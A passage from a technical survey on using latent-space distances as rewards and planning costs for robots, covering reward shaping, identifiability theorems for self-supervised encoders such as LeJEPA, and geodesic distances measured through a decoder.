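which gives $b = 6/(1+k^2)$. With $k = 1$, the robot leaves both objects 3 cm off. With $k = 3$, it leaves the block 0.6 cm off and the arm 5.4 cm off, and with $k = 1/3$ these numbers swap. If it had time to remove both errors, it would do so for every $k$.

In practice, the planner nearly always chooses among near misses, even when the robot is physically able to reach the goal. LeWorldModel's 9,000 candidate plans probably don't include a perfect one. Its predictor also makes errors, so the predicted encoding of a perfect plan's outcome may not equal the encoding of the goal image.

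### Rewards summed over time

When the return sums latent-distance rewards over all steps, the exact form of the distance can change the optimum even if the goal is reachable. Two paths of two steps each can illustrate this.

| Path | Distances to goal | Final distance | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, then 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2, then 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

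Path A spends one step at distance 3 and then reaches the goal, while path B spends two steps at distance 2 and never reaches it. An agent that minimises summed distance takes A, but one that minimises summed squared distance takes B, because $3^2 > 2^2 + 2^2$. The agents choose differently even though both costs have the same goal states and rank single states in the same order of closeness. For a cost of $d^p$, the preference flips at $p = \log 2/\log 1.5$, or about 1.71.

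Longer episodes favour A, because each extra step at distance 2 adds to B's penalty. But the two distances conflict again when the detour is longer. Suppose an agent at distance 2 can either stay there forever or reach the goal by going around a wall, spending $n$ steps at distance 10 on the way. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the discount in *Imagine Beyond!*, the total penalty for staying is 100 under plain distance and 200 under squared distance. The detour is better for $n$ up to 11 under plain distance, but only up to 2 under squared distance.

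Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, ran an experiment much like the two-path example. They froze a LeWorldModel network, trained a small additional network whose distances reflect how far apart in time two states are, and planned with those distances. One version of the planner averaged the distance to the goal over all predicted states, and the other used only the last one or two. In the Cube task, the first version succeeded in 4.0% of trials and the second in 63.3%. Plans in this task covered only two predicted states, so the versions differed only in whether the first state counted. Yu and Ye explain that the arm has to approach and grasp the cube before moving it, and that the learned distance may still place these necessary states far from the goal.

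Scoring only the last states also worked better for a four-legged robot in a maze (58.7% against 48.3%) and in Push-T (51.3% against 42.0%). In a navigation task with four rooms, averaging over the whole path did slightly better (81.3% against 78.7%), but the difference is within statistical error.

### Success within a radius

With a thresholded reward, changing the encoder can alter which states fall within the radius $\delta$ and count as successes. Suppose one encoder represents each centimetre of block error and arm error as one latent unit, and a second doubles the block's coordinate and halves the arm's. Both use $\delta = 5$.

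| Final state | Latent distance, first encoder | Latent distance, second encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Block 4 cm off, arm exact | 4 (success) | 8 (failure) |
| Block exact, arm 8 cm off | 8 (failure) | 4 (success) |

Measured in physical errors, the region that earns the reward is a circle of radius 5 cm under the first encoder and an ellipse under the second. The ellipse allows up to 2.5 cm of block error or 10 cm of arm error. Changing the radius would resize the ellipse but never make it a circle. The size of the region also affects where the agent ends up. In *Imagine Beyond!*, for example, the agent can earn the reward only once per attempt, so it gains nothing by moving closer after crossing the boundary.

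Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021), in *Wish You Were Here*, used the data to choose the radius. They trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as plugging in a 3.5 mm audio jack, with the help of successful demonstrations. They encoded the demonstrations, measured the latent distance between states $m$ steps apart, and set

$$\varepsilon = \mu + k\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those distances and $k$ is a number the designer picks. They used $m = 10$ for two of the tasks and $m = 5$ for the two hardest. This rule corrects for the overall scale of latent space: if an encoder doubled every coordinate, $\varepsilon$ would double too, and the same states would count as successes. It doesn't correct for unequal stretching, because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ combine all directions into one number.

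The choice of $m$ also matters. Demonstrations move slowly through the difficult stages, where consecutive states are nearly identical, so with $m = 1$ the radius can be so small that real successes fall outside it. A large $m$ makes the radius large enough to include failures. Davchev and colleagues acknowledge that a plug can be within $\varepsilon$ of its target without being in the socket. They therefore kept a separate reward for completing the task and used the latent radius to score additional practice goals.

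In *Imagine Beyond!*, the agent's VAE is retrained every 5,000 steps at first and every 10,000 steps later, so a fixed latent radius can accept different states after each round. The researchers measure final performance in true coordinates, where the agent has to come within 0.15 units of the goal in a maze 6 units wide. They write $\delta$ for both this radius and the latent one, and their tables of settings list no separate latent value. A latent radius of 0.15 would match 0.15 maze units only where the VAE preserved scale.

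### Several goals and merged states

Applying an increasing function to distance preserves the ranking of outcomes for one fixed goal, but it can change comparisons between goals. Suppose a designer supplies photographs of two acceptable outcomes and the agent pursues whichever it can get closer to. It can finish at distance 2 from the first or distance 3 from the second, so it pursues the first. Another encoder doubles all distances around the first goal, which makes them 4 and 3, and the agent switches to the second. A similar problem arises when one policy is trained to maximise its average reward over many goals. If the network can't master them all, training will tend to favour goals where errors produce large latent distances.

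If the encoder isn't injective, a state other than the goal can get a perfect score. An encoder that ignores the block gives distance zero to every state in which the arm is parked correctly, so the robot can get the best possible reward without touching the block. A later change of latent coordinates can't fix this, because states that differ only in the block's position already have the same latent vector. Even a perfect image encoder merges some states, since a photograph of a block on its mark doesn't show whether the block is resting there or sliding past.

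An encoder can also nearly merge states. If it shrinks the block's coordinate a thousandfold, the goal is still the only state at distance zero, but small prediction errors can hide the difference between a block on its mark and one far away.

### Rewards with the same optimal policies

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) is the classic account of when a change of reward is safe. It deals with reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to speed up learning. The added rewards can produce behaviour the designer didn't want. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so the cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) uses this case to explain Ng and colleagues' solution in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their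 paper.

Their solution is to assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the first term vanishes as $T$ grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't control. The extra reward therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the agent gains nothing by riding in a circle. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other added reward preserves the optimal policies in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) extends this result to many cases where the designer knows that some moves are impossible but doesn't know the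 rest of the dynamics.

A latent distance $d$ can serve as a potential $\Phi = -d$. The added reward is then $d(s) - \gamma d(s')$, which encourages the agent to approach the goal and penalizes it for retreating. A designer with a trustworthy task reward can add this term using any encoder, however distorted, and keep the same optimal policies. In a grid world that Klassen describes, Ng and colleagues set the potential to minus the number of moves to the goal, divided by 0.8 because moves succeeded about 80% of the time. They also tried half that potential. By the theorem, both potentials preserve the optimal policies, so the scale can affect only how fast the agent learns.

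In finite episodes, the potential must also be zero at the end, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) notes. Otherwise the cancellation leaves a term that depends on the final state. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi = -d$, the added reward sums to $d(s_0) - d(s_T)$, which in effect rewards a smaller final distance.

In most of the systems described so far, however, the latent distance is the entire reward. Nair and colleagues gave their agent a reward of $-d$ at every step, with no underlying task reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robot learning has likewise relied on direct shaping rewards that lack the guarantee.

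Could two such rewards, based on distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, still be equivalent? *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition for two rewards to rank all policies alike, crediting the proof to Skalse and Abate (2023). The rewards may differ only by potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. When outcomes are predictable, changes of the last kind have no effect on any move the agent can make. The condition is then that some constant $c > 0$ and potential $\Phi$ satisfy

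$$c\,d_1(s') - d_2(s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for every possible move from $s$ to $s'$.

Assume the agent can also stand still. It can then arrive at $s'$ either from $s$ or from $s'$ itself. The left side is the same in both cases, so $\Phi(s) = \Phi(s')$. Repeating the argument from state to state shows that $\Phi$ is constant, and so is the left side. Both distances are zero at the goal, so if the goal is among these states, the left side is zero everywhere and

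$$d_2 = c\,d_1.$$

For a given goal, only uniform rescaling of the distance is sure to preserve the ranking of policies. Rotating latent space leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, so it preserves the ranking, with a scaling factor of $c = 1$. Squaring the distance, stretching one coordinate and stirring generally don't rescale distances uniformly, so they can change the ranking.

Jenner and colleagues describe a check that compares two-step routes with the same start and end, and doesn't require solving for $\Phi$. If the difference between two rewards is pure shaping, it must add up to the same total on all of these routes. For latent distances, the totals can differ only because of the midpoints, since the routes share their endpoints. If three routes have midpoints at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the goal, the squared distance minus $c$ times the plain distance is $1 - c$, $4 - 2c$ and $9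 - 3c$. The first two are equal only if $c = 3$, and the last two only if $c = 5$, so no rescaling makes the rewards equivalent.

Two rewards that fail these tests can still share an optimal policy in a particular environment, even if they rank the other policies differently. Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for this too. Rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ have the same optimal policies if and only if there is a function $\Psi$ such that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

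$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. Here $S'$ is the next state, and $\Psi(s)$ is the best return available from $s$ under $R_2$. The condition depends on where each action leads, so the same two distances can agree in one environment and disagree in another. On an open floor, one route may be closest to the goal at every step, and then plain and squared distance both select it. Adding a wall can create the kind of detour on which they disagree.

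### Slow learning and wrong optima

A poor distance can make the best behaviour hard to find, or it can make the wrong behaviour optimal. A very small success radius makes the best behaviour hard to find because the agent rarely receives any reward to learn from. A cost that barely changes far from the goal has a similar effect. Yu and Ye found this in LeWorldModel on two navigation tasks, where states one model step apart had nearly the same average squared distance to a remote goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* reports false low-cost regions, which can trap a planner even when the true goal has a lower cost. More training or a wider search can help in these cases. If the optimum is wrong, a better optimiser only finds the wrong behaviour more reliably. In the two-path example, a perfect planner that minimises summed squared distance always takes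 path B.

Success rates don't show whether a distance makes the search harder or the optimum worse. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) compared planning distances using the same trained model and search method for each task. In Push-T, Euclidean distance succeeded in 86.0% of trials, against 69.0% for a learned estimate of travel time. In a simple two-room task, the rates were 99% and 100%, respectively. The distance caused the 17-point gap in Push-T, but the gap could reflect either problem or both.

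A more informative test is to compare the cost of the failed plan with that of a plan known to succeed. If the successful plan has the lower cost, the search missed it. If it has the higher cost, searching longer wouldn't have helped, because the planner picks the plan with the lowest cost. The cause could still be a bad prediction rather than a bad distance. To tell which, Zeng and colleagues returned the simulator to the moment of the decision, carried out candidate plans and encoded the resulting images. If the successful plan still has the higher cost with these real encodings, a better predictor won't fix the ranking, and the designer has to change the encoder or the distance.

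## Conditions under which training fixes the geometry

Training can determine latent distances completely if the world that generates the data meets certain conditions. The strongest result of this kind concerns LeJEPA, the training method from which LeWorldModel takes SIGReg. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the encoder recovers the variables underlying the images up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. LeJEPA can avoid the general non-uniqueness of nonlinear latent models because it learns from related pairs of images.

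### A Gaussian world observed in pairs

The world has $N$ hidden variables $z$, such as the positions of a block and an arm, and an unknown function $g$ turns them into an image $x = g(z)$. Klindt and colleagues assume that the variables are independent of one another, that their distribution stays the same over time, and that each variable's next value is a function of its present value plus independent noise. For their main theorem they also assume that the variables are standard Gaussian and change by

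$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

Each step pulls the variables toward zero and adds just enough noise to keep their variance at one. The constant $\rho$ is the correlation between a variable's values in the two images of a pair, so a pair with $\rho = 0.95$ resembles two nearby video frames.

The encoder $f$ receives only the images. Let $h = f \circ g$ be the resulting map from true variables to latent vectors. Training solves

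$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The quantity to minimise is the alignment loss, which draws the encodings of a pair together. The constraint is an idealised SIGReg that training satisfies exactly. (Basic LeJEPA has no predictor.) Since every output has variance one, expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(z') - h(z)\rVert^2\big] = 2N - 2\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbb{E}[h_i(z')\,h_i(z)].$$

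Training therefore looks for the outputs that correlate most strongly between the two images.

### Why nonlinear outputs lose correlation

Any function of a Gaussian variable with finite variance is a weighted sum of a constant and the Hermite polynomials $z$, $z^2 - 1$, $z^3 - 3z$ and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another. Averaging over the noise shows what one step does to the first two:

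$$\mathbb{E}[z' \mid z] = \rho z, \qquad \mathbb{E}[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2 z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2(z^2 - 1).$$

In general, a step multiplies the polynomial of degree $d$ by $\rho^d$. Polynomials of different degrees also stay uncorrelated across the pair. If an output has a fraction $w_d$ of its variance in degree $d$, its correlation between the two images is

$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots \;\le\; \rho,$$

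with equality only if $w_1 = 1$. With $\rho = 0.95$, a linear output has correlation 0.95, a quadratic one 0.90 and a cubic one 0.86. An output that is 90% linear and 10% cubic by variance gets 0.941, so training can still improve it. Products of different variables count as nonlinear too: $z_1 z_2$ has degree two.

The best outputs are therefore linear, $h(z) = Qz$. The Gaussian constraint rules out the stretches that Zhang and colleagues' prediction loss alone can allow, so $Q$ is a rotation or reflection.

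Alignment excludes nonlinear maps such as the stirring map $S$, which the Gaussian constraint alone would allow. When the noise between the two images is very small, the alignment loss is proportional to the average squared stretch, $\mathbb{E}\lVert J_h(z)\rVert_F^2$, where $J_h$ is the matrix of derivatives of $h$. In two dimensions this is 2 for a rotation and $2 + 2\pi^2$ for the stirring map, so stirring makes the loss about eleven times as large. Klindt and colleagues scrambled two Gaussian variables with this map, and the encoder they trained on the result unscrambled them.

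### The four theorems

By the identifiability theorem, any map $h$ that satisfies the Gaussian constraint has an alignment loss of at least $2(1-\rho)N$, with equality if and only if $h(z) = Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. When equality holds, the encodings also change over time exactly as the true variables do.

A converse theorem shows how much depends on the Gaussian assumption. It covers any world with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise. If every encoder that minimises the alignment loss with whitened outputs is linear, then the variables must be Gaussian. An encoder under this loss picks out the slowest-changing features it can find, so it recovers a variable linearly only if the variable itself is its own slowest feature. For a variable with density $p$, mean zero and constant noise strength $K$, that requires

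$$K\,(\log p)'(z) = -\lambda z$$

for some $\lambda > 0$, and only a Gaussian density satisfies this equation. For other distributions the slowest feature is an increasing or decreasing function of the variable, but a curved one.

Suppose a drawer drifts at random over 20 cm of travel and is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Its slowest feature is $\sqrt2\,\sin(\pi(p-10)/20)$, where $p$ is its position in centimetres. If the encoder outputs this feature, the 2 cm from $p = 10$ to $p = 12$ have a latent length of 0.44, while the 2 cm from 17 to 19 have a length of 0.14. If the encoder instead applies the increasing function of $p$ that makes its output standard Gaussian, the lengths are 0.25 and 0.61. So a whitening loss and a Gaussian loss can distort distances along the same drawer's travel in opposite directions.

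Gaussian variables alone don't guarantee linear recovery either. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that some transitions preserve a Gaussian distribution but don't have the form the paper assumes. One example flips the sign of values between −1 and 1, then shrinks all values and adds noise.

The approximation theorem allows for imperfect training. Let $\delta$ be the excess of the alignment loss over the best value for outputs with the same total variance, and let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the outputs' covariance is from the identity. Then some rotation or reflection $Q$ satisfies

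$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h(z) - Qz\rVert^2\big] \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.01$ and perfect whitening, the squared error is at most 0.116, compared with a total variance of $N$.

The planning theorem applies to costs that don't change when the state is rotated or reflected. If $h(z) = Qz$, a planner that uses such a cost in latent space finds the same best plan, with the same value, as one that works with the true variables. Squared distance to a fixed vector fails this condition, since rotating the state alone can carry it away from the goal. But a latent planner encodes the goal image with the same encoder, so the goal $z^*$ becomes $Qz^*$, and

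$$\lVert Qz - Qz^*\rVert^2 = (z-z^*)^\top Q^\top Q\,(z-z^*) = \lVert z - z^*\rVert^2.$$

The condition therefore holds when state and goal rotate together, but not when the designer rescales one learned coordinate to give the block more weight, because that coordinate may be an unknown mixture of block and arm. The theorem also assumes the effects of actions are known, but a real planner has to learn them.

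### Synthetic data and a robot arm

Klindt and colleagues measured recovery by fitting a linear map between the true and learned variables and reporting $R^2$, the share of variance the fit explains. With up to 2,048 Gaussian variables, SIGReg reached an $R^2$ above 0.999. With 4,096 variables, $R^2$ fell to 0.66 at a batch size of 256, but raising the batch size to 1,024 restored it to 0.999. The encoder's architecture could exactly invert the scrambling, so these runs test the training procedure, not whether an ordinary image network could do the same. When they varied the distribution of the variables from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, recovery was best when the variables were Gaussian, as the converse theorem predicts. The loss from non-Gaussian variables can be modest. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) computed the best possible linear recovery for seven physical systems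 and found an $R^2$ of about 0.99 for the chaotic ones and 0.90 for the others.

A harder test used images of Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. It compared two data sets, using the same renderer and type of encoder for both. In the first, the joint angles were Gaussian and changed by the assumed rule, and the $R^2$ rose from 0.67 at $\rho = 0.3$ to 0.95 at $\rho = 0.99$. In the second, the angles came from 10,000 episodes in the LeWorldModel data of Maes and colleagues, in which a trained policy moved the arm. For pairs of images from these episodes, the joint angles never explained more than about half of the encoding's variance, whatever the time gap between the images.

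At the best gap, eight frames, a linear fit from encoding to angles did better, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. But a latent-distance reward uses the whole encoding, including the half that isn't linear in the angles. The policy's data broke several assumptions at once: the wrist favoured two positions, the joints moved at different speeds, and angles wrapped around. The experiment can't separate their effects, but it shows that how the data were collected can determine whether the same arm has a recoverable geometry.

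To test planning, Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines in latent space between the encodings of start and goal images and looked up the nearest stored image at each point. The Gaussian encoder gave paths through joint space about as short as those of an oracle that knew the angles, while the policy-data encoder gave longer ones. No action had to produce the motion, so this tests the geometry but not control.

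### How far the theorem reaches in practice

The assumption that all variables change at the same speed matters. Suppose the arm's position has a correlation of 0.98 between images and the block's only 0.95. The square of the arm's position then has a correlation of $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$, which is higher than the block's. An encoder with two outputs can therefore do better by recording the arm's position and its square and omitting the block. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in their experiments. Avoiding it requires the fastest variable to change less than twice as fast as the slowest.

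The theorems also assume that the encoder has exactly as many outputs as the world has variables. With eight true variables and up to 16 outputs, the surplus outputs collapsed and recovery stayed near 0.99. With two variables scrambled by the stirring map, however, the surplus outputs encoded nonlinear functions of the variables, and a linear function of the true variables explained only 61% to 73% of the encoding.

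In *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) treat the identifiability theorem as the precondition for physically meaningful latent distances, and they describe LeWorldModel as exactly the system their theory formalises. LeWorldModel has 192 outputs, but an image of Push-T depends on only five numbers: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. If the outputs were uncorrelated and each had variance one, as SIGReg demands, linear functions of those five numbers could account for at most 5 of the 192 units of variance. The rest would have to come from nonlinear functions of them. SIGReg's constraints hold only approximately in practice, but the theorem still doesn't establish that LeWorldModel's distances are distances between physical states.

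LeWorldModel's predictor could also hide a nonlinear distortion, but Klindt and colleagues found no sign of this in a test with eight variables, where $R^2$ was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network. They have no proof that this holds generally. On photographs, linear classifiers detected annotated factors such as pose and background more accurately from the latents of a LeJEPA encoder than from those of encoders trained on the same images with two other methods. This supports linear recovery but can't confirm that the latent distances are right, because stretching latent space changes distances while leaving linear classifiers equally accurate.

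### Directions and joint angles

Joint angles and viewing directions don't lie in a flat space, because turning far enough leads back to the start. Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to such variables in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*. They replace additive noise with random motion along a curved surface and train the encodings to match the distribution on that surface instead of a Gaussian. Linear recovery then requires the coordinates of the surrounding space to be the slowest features of the motion, with no nonlinear feature equally slow. Spheres meet this condition when the states are uniformly distributed, and so do tori (the shape formed by two joint angles) whose two circles have equal radius. The only remaining freedom is a rotation or reflection that maps the surface onto itself.

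The Gaussian is therefore unique only among the flat, additive-noise worlds of the converse theorem. A sphere allows a tighter error bound because nonlinear outputs are easier to exclude. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the nonlinear feature most correlated between the two images has correlation $\rho^3$, compared with $\rho^2$ in the Gaussian world. This advantage shrinks as the dimension grows.

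Nicollier and colleagues trained encoders on rendered images from three worlds, using each of three target distributions in every world. The table gives the $R^2$ for recovering the true state from the encoding.

| True state | Gaussian target | Sphere target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position in a plane | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction on a sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
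| Two joint angles on a torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

The 0.996 is the average of the five runs, out of ten, that succeeded. The other five averaged 0.597, which Nicollier and colleagues attribute to poor local minima.

With a Gaussian target, the encoding of the viewing direction was almost perfectly linear in the true direction ($R^2 = 0.997$), but recovering the true direction from the encoding scored only 0.669. Both results would be expected if the encoder projected the sphere onto a plane, keeping two of its three coordinates. Each direction on the front would then share an encoding with one on the back, so a robot could match the goal's encoding while looking at the wrong side of the object. A designer who wants reliable distances therefore has to know the shape of the state space before choosing the loss.

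### Recovery from other assumptions

Other results assume Gaussian prediction errors rather than a particular overall distribution of the latents. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) let the next state depend nonlinearly on the past, but require the noise around the prediction to be Gaussian with the same covariance everywhere. If the encoder is invertible on the data and the predictions range over the whole latent space, matching this noise recovers the true variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Most nonlinear maps would distort the noise differently in different places, and training would penalize the mismatch. In a simulation with nonlinear motion and swirled images, the method reached an $R^2$ of 0.94. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) proves affine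 recovery for a model with a smooth, injective decoder and similar Gaussian transitions.

These theorems exclude the stirring map, but they still allow an affine map to stretch the block's direction relative to the arm's. Without a further constraint on scale, they therefore don't determine which of two near misses is closer to the goal.

Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use actions to separate the variables. For $d$ variables, they require $2d + 1$ actions that change the transitions in sufficiently different ways, so two variables need five such actions. Each learned coordinate then depends on only one true variable, but it can be any smooth invertible function of that variable. The block's position, for example, might appear as its logarithm or its cube. These coordinates are easier to interpret than coordinates recovered up to a rotation, but the distances measured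 in them are less determined.

*DSReg* keeps the distances of the Gaussian theorem and also finds the individual variables. Suppose the block affects one set of pixels and the arm another. A rotation that mixes the two variables makes each latent coordinate affect both sets, so DSReg searches for the rotation in which the pixels depend on the latent coordinates as sparsely as possible. If no two variables affect exactly the same pixels, and their effects don't cancel by coincidence, this recovers each variable up to sign and order. A planner that uses the ordinary cost behaves as before, but the designer could now give the block's coordinate more weight.

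### The data set as exchange rate

The identifiability theorem compares the encoder's output with true variables that already have variance one. Physical quantities don't come that way. If quantity $s_i$ has mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in the data, the corresponding variable is $z_i = (s_i - m_i)/\sigma_i$, and the identified distance to a goal $s^*$ is

$$\lVert h - h^*\rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{(s_i - s_i^*)^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

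Each error is divided by the standard deviation of that quantity in the data. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 cm for a robot's gripper position and 1 cm for a button's travel. Then a gripper 10 cm from its goal and a button 1 cm from its goal count as equal errors.

Suppose a robot must choose between an outcome with the gripper 5 cm off and the button correct, and one with the gripper correct and the button 0.4 cm off. The squared latent distances to the goal are 0.25 and 0.16, so the robot chooses the second and leaves the button partly unpressed. If the designer then collects new data in which the gripper roams more widely, with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and retrains the encoder, the first squared distance falls to 0.06 and the robot presses the button correctly. The goal image, the loss and the architecture are the same in both cases, and the old and new encoders both recover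 their variables perfectly.

Correlations in the data also affect the distance. If the physical quantities are linear mixtures of the independent variables and have covariance matrix $C$, the squared distance becomes $(s - s^*)^\top C^{-1}(s - s^*)$. Suppose a gripper usually carries a cube, and their positions along a table each have a standard deviation of 10 cm, with a correlation of 0.9. If both objects are 10 cm from their goals in the same direction, the squared distance is 1.05. If the gripper is at its goal and only the cube is displaced by 10 cm, the squared distance is 5.3, because the data rarely contain such a separation. A planner that minimizes this distance would therefore choose the first outcome over the second, even though the first leaves both objects out of place.

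A different loss can change how much an error in one object's position counts relative to an error in another's. If a model of the kind that Mikulasch and Zenke describe assumes equal prediction noise in every latent direction, each object's error is measured in units of its unpredictable movement per time step. If that movement is 2 cm for the gripper and 0.05 cm for the button, 1 cm of button error counts as much as 40 cm of gripper error, compared with 10 cm under whitening. Both distances can be fully identifiable under their own assumptions.

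Under the planning theorem, latent plans are optimal in the sense that they match the best plans for squared distance between the standardised variables. The theorem does not imply that the designer wants to minimise that distance. It matches the designer's objective only if the designer weights each independent factor in proportion to $1/\sigma_i^2$, which gives a swaying curtain the same weight per standard deviation as the block. How much of the distance in trained encoders task variables account for is an empirical question.

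Linear recovery makes the weights easier to correct. If the encoding is exactly a linear function of $N$ standardised variables, the designer can convert it back to centimetres using measured positions from $N + 1$ suitably varied images, and then choose a weight for each object. This requires the designer to name and measure the relevant objects, which using a goal image was meant to avoid.

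## Distances measured along the data surface

If a model has a decoder, one can measure latent distance without naming objects or assuming how the world changes. The method is to decode every point on a path between two latent vectors and add up how much the image changes along the way. A reparametrization moves the latent vectors but does not change the decoded images, so the total stays the same. The total does depend on how one measures the difference between nearly identical images, and that choice matters a great deal for camera images.

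### The length of a decoded path

Let $g$ be a decoder that turns $d$ latent coordinates into $D$ pixel values. A small latent step $\delta$ changes the decoded image by about $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J(z)$ is the $D \times d$ matrix of derivatives of $g$. The squared size of the change is

$$\lVert g(z+\delta) - g(z)\rVert^2 \approx \delta^\top M(z)\,\delta, \qquad M(z) = J(z)^\top J(z).$$

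The matrix $M(z)$ is the pullback metric. It works like the matrix $A$ in the Mahalanobis distance, except that it varies from place to place. Adding up the small steps along a latent curve $\gamma(t)$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, gives the length of the curve:

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \sqrt{\dot\gamma(t)^\top M(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)}\;dt.$$

The decoded images form a surface in image space. The geodesic distance between two latent vectors is the length of the shortest path along that surface between their decoded images.

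The geodesic distance between two images, measured along the data surface, can be much larger than the direct pixel distance between them. For example, when a white puck, 10 pixels by 10, slides sideways across a black table, each pixel of travel brightens 10 pixels at its front edge and darkens 10 at its back edge. With brightness running from 0 to 1, this adds $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ to the geodesic distance, which reaches about 45 after 10 pixels of travel and 447 after 100. The direct pixel distance is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ in both cases, because it stops growing once the puck no longer overlaps its starting position.

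Finding the shortest curve takes an optimisation. Syrota and colleagues start with the straight latent line between the two points and add a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, that is zero at both ends. They decode a series of points $\gamma(t_i)$ along the result and adjust the spline by gradient descent to minimise the energy

$$E(\gamma) \approx \frac{1}{2\Delta t}\sum_i \lVert g(\gamma(t_i)) - g(\gamma(t_{i-1}))\rVert^2.$$

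Minimising the length directly would be unstable, because a curve's length doesn't depend on the speed of travel along it, so infinitely many solutions have the same length. Minimising the energy avoids this, because the energy is lowest for the shortest curve at constant speed. Another method solves a system of differential equations, but it needs derivatives of the Jacobian, which take a lot of computation for a neural network. *Fast and Robust Shortest Paths on Manifolds Learned from Data* (2019) develops a faster solver. Even so, a planner that scores 9,000 candidate outcomes, as LeWorldModel's does, would need a separate optimisation for each one.

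### One curve in two coordinate systems

A decoder with one latent coordinate and two "pixels" shows why the result doesn't depend on the coordinates. Let

$$g(z) = (z, z^2), \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2z \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M(z) = 1 + 4z^2.$$

The decoded points form a parabola. The length from $z = a$ to $z = b$ is

$$\int_a^b \sqrt{1+4z^2}\,dz = \Big[\tfrac{z}{2}\sqrt{1+4z^2} + \tfrac14 \operatorname{arsinh}(2z)\Big]_a^b,$$

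which is 1.48 from 0 to 1 and 3.17 from 1 to 2. The second step is longer because the second pixel rises by 3 instead of 1.

Replacing the coordinate $z$ by $w = z^3$ changes the decoder to $(w^{1/3}, w^{2/3})$, which produces the same parabola. Hauberg (2025) also uses this change in an exercise in *Differential geometry for generative modeling*.

| | From $z=0$ to $z=1$ | From $z=1$ to $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|
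| Gap in $z$ | 1 | 1 |
| Gap in $w = z^3$ | 1 | 7 |
| Length of the decoded curve | 1.48 | 3.17 |

The metric changes by exactly the amount needed to cancel the stretch. At $z = 2$, $w$ grows 12 times as fast as $z$, and the metric falls from 17 to $17/144$, so a small stretch of the parabola has length $\sqrt{17}\,dz$ in either system. (At $w = 0$ the new metric is infinite, because the cube root has infinite slope there, but the length remains finite.)

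Suppose the goal is at $z = 1$ and an agent can end at $z = 0$ or $z = 2$. The two outcomes are equally far from the goal in $z$, but $z = 0$ is nearer in $w$. In the coordinate $z^{1/3}$, the distances are 1 and 0.26, so $z = 2$ is nearer. If distance is measured along the parabola, $z = 0$ is nearer in all three coordinates.

### Four assumptions and an isometry

Syrota and colleagues prove that this works for every reparametrization that training cannot detect. They require smooth decoders and four further assumptions:

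- **A1.** The latent space is compact, meaning closed and bounded. This is a technical condition, which one can meet by restricting attention to a bounded region after training.
- **A2.** The decoder is injective, so different latent vectors give different images.
- **A3.** The Jacobian has full column rank everywhere, so every small latent step changes the image.
- **A4.** All the decoders that the model allows produce the same set of images.

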